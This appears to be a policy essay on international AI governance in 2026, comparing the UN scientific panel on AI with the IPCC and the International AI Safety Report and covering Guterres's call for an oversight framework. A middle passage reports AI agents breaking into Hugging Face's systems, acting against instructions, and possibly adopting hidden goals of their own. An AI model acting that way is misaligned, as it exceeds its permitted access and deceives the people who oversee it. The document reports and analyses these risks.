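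The drawback is that each delegation has something close to a veto. China might oppose a sentence on hacking by state-linked groups, and the United States might oppose one on the concentration of computing power. The scientists might keep both sentences by making them vaguer. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

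An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, most of it spent on drafting and several rounds of review. The approval meeting lasts only a week or two, but it still slows the earlier work, because writers who know that nearly 200 governments will contest each line have good reason to check everything again. Approval also requires a text that won't need updating while governments negotiate it.

When governments designed the UN panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely won, so no assembly of governments sets the panel's procedures. The panel therefore has more freedom than the IPCC, but fewer governments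 have a stake in defending what it writes.

As a compromise, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a separate advisory council that could review the report and add to it but not approve its wording. Under the full proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), working groups would publish every six months so that the annual report could draw on finished work. The council would have let governments object publicly without letting them delete anything. It would probably have suited the developing countries better than the arrangement they got.

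Leaving out line-by-line approval was the right choice for AI in 2026. The United States opposed the panel's existence, so a process that needed its consent to each sentence might have produced no report at all. Line-by-line approval could become the better choice if Washington and Beijing ever wanted a short list of agreed facts to negotiate from, because twenty sentences approved by both would be more useful to them than a 200-page report that neither had accepted.

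### Two reports, one chair

Two scientific assessments, a summit series, the G7 and China's new organisation in Shanghai all deal with AI, so duplication is an obvious complaint. Brookings listed five large international gatherings on AI in roughly six weeks of mid-2026. Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel. At least three other panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Balaraman Ravindran of India and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, also worked on the 2026 report.

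In 2026 the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable models, partly to complement the UN panel. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. That leaves the UN panel to cover farming, schools and human rights, where it has members the Safety Report lacks. Both still cover hacking, biological misuse and loss of control, the three subjects that matter most in talks between governments.

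Some repetition between the two reports is useful, because a government that distrusts a British-run report may accept the UN's. But governments should not treat the UN report as independent confirmation of the other, because the same scientist leads both and both use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and acting too late.

### Who picks the experts, and who pays them

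Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee reflected a general worry that governments will choose loyal people instead of well-qualified ones. The UN's rules limit this risk. Governments can nominate candidates, but the secretary-general's list came out of a review by three UN bodies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. One biased member in 40 also cannot decide the text. The risk is even smaller for the Safety Report, because a politically chosen adviser can only comment on it.

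Commercial ties may be the larger problem. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Excluding such people would leave out some of those who know frontier models best, so the usual remedy is disclosure. The panel's founding resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and requires donations to be made public, but it does not require anyone to publish the candidates' disclosures. A writer for Tech Policy Press found no evidence that companies had captured the panel but asked for a public, itemised account of each member's interests, which the panel could provide without anyone's permission.

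The same critic objected that the preliminary report smooths over disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report's statement that no member endorses every point doesn't identify the disputed points. The criticism is fair, and adopting the Safety Report's rule on recording dissent would be an easy fix.

The wording of an assessment is still political when governments do not take part in drafting it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argued that it leaves out the people who design and train these systems, and that policies that borrow the definition will too. He acknowledged that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A reader of the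 whole report would not be misled, but officials tend to copy definitions into laws without the surrounding text.

### Evidence that ages within months

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of

2<sup>t/d</sup>

Over a year, task length would multiply by about 3.3 at the slower rate and by 8 at the faster one. The Safety Report's figures are close to the slower rate. In early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would multiply task length by more than 1,200. A yearly report is therefore somewhat old by the time its successor appears, and a report on the IPCC's schedule would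 describe technology no longer in use.

Both bodies publish shorter documents between their annual reports. The Safety Report's team published two updates in 2025. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

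The members concluded that the incident showed people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Their graver concern for the future was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find their uncertainty reassuring. Within about two months, governments had a common description of the incident. Without it, they might have argued for months about whether the incident mattered.

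The panel produced its brief quickly by checking it less. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. This is acceptable if readers know which kind of document they have. Some findings also go out of date faster than others. A benchmark score may be useless by the end of the year, but the finding that most countries cannot test a frontier model for themselves will probably hold for years.

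Two days later, on 23 September, Bengio published a speech he had given to the UN Security Council. In it he said that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions" and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He is entitled to say so, and few people are better qualified, but he also leads two bodies that promise not to recommend policy. A government that dislikes his warnings can use them to discount those bodies' reports.

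### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres had asked for globally harmonised rules when he opened the Dialogue in July. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

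The next day, the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that the UN's new panel gives every country the same evidence and its new Dialogue gives every country a voice. He said governments should use them to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted AI companies held to account, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are.

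The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In their final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, they asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed regional pools of shared chips. Such investment would help more countries check models for themselves, but the Call did not provide the framework or overseer that Guterres had asked for.

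Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had already called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September President Trump had gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. His administration prefers that approach and voted against the scientific panel, so it is very unlikely to accept independent UN oversight. China supports a central role for the UN but has not said it would let outsiders inspect its companies' models.

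A year is also short by UN standards. Governments needed eleven months to turn an agreed idea for a panel into a resolution, and that panel has no power over anyone. The most realistic route is through the consultations in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens that September. These might produce a short text on testing and incident reporting by Guterres's deadline, but binding oversight would take much longer. Guterres will not be in office to push for either, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. Governments may also decide at the review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.
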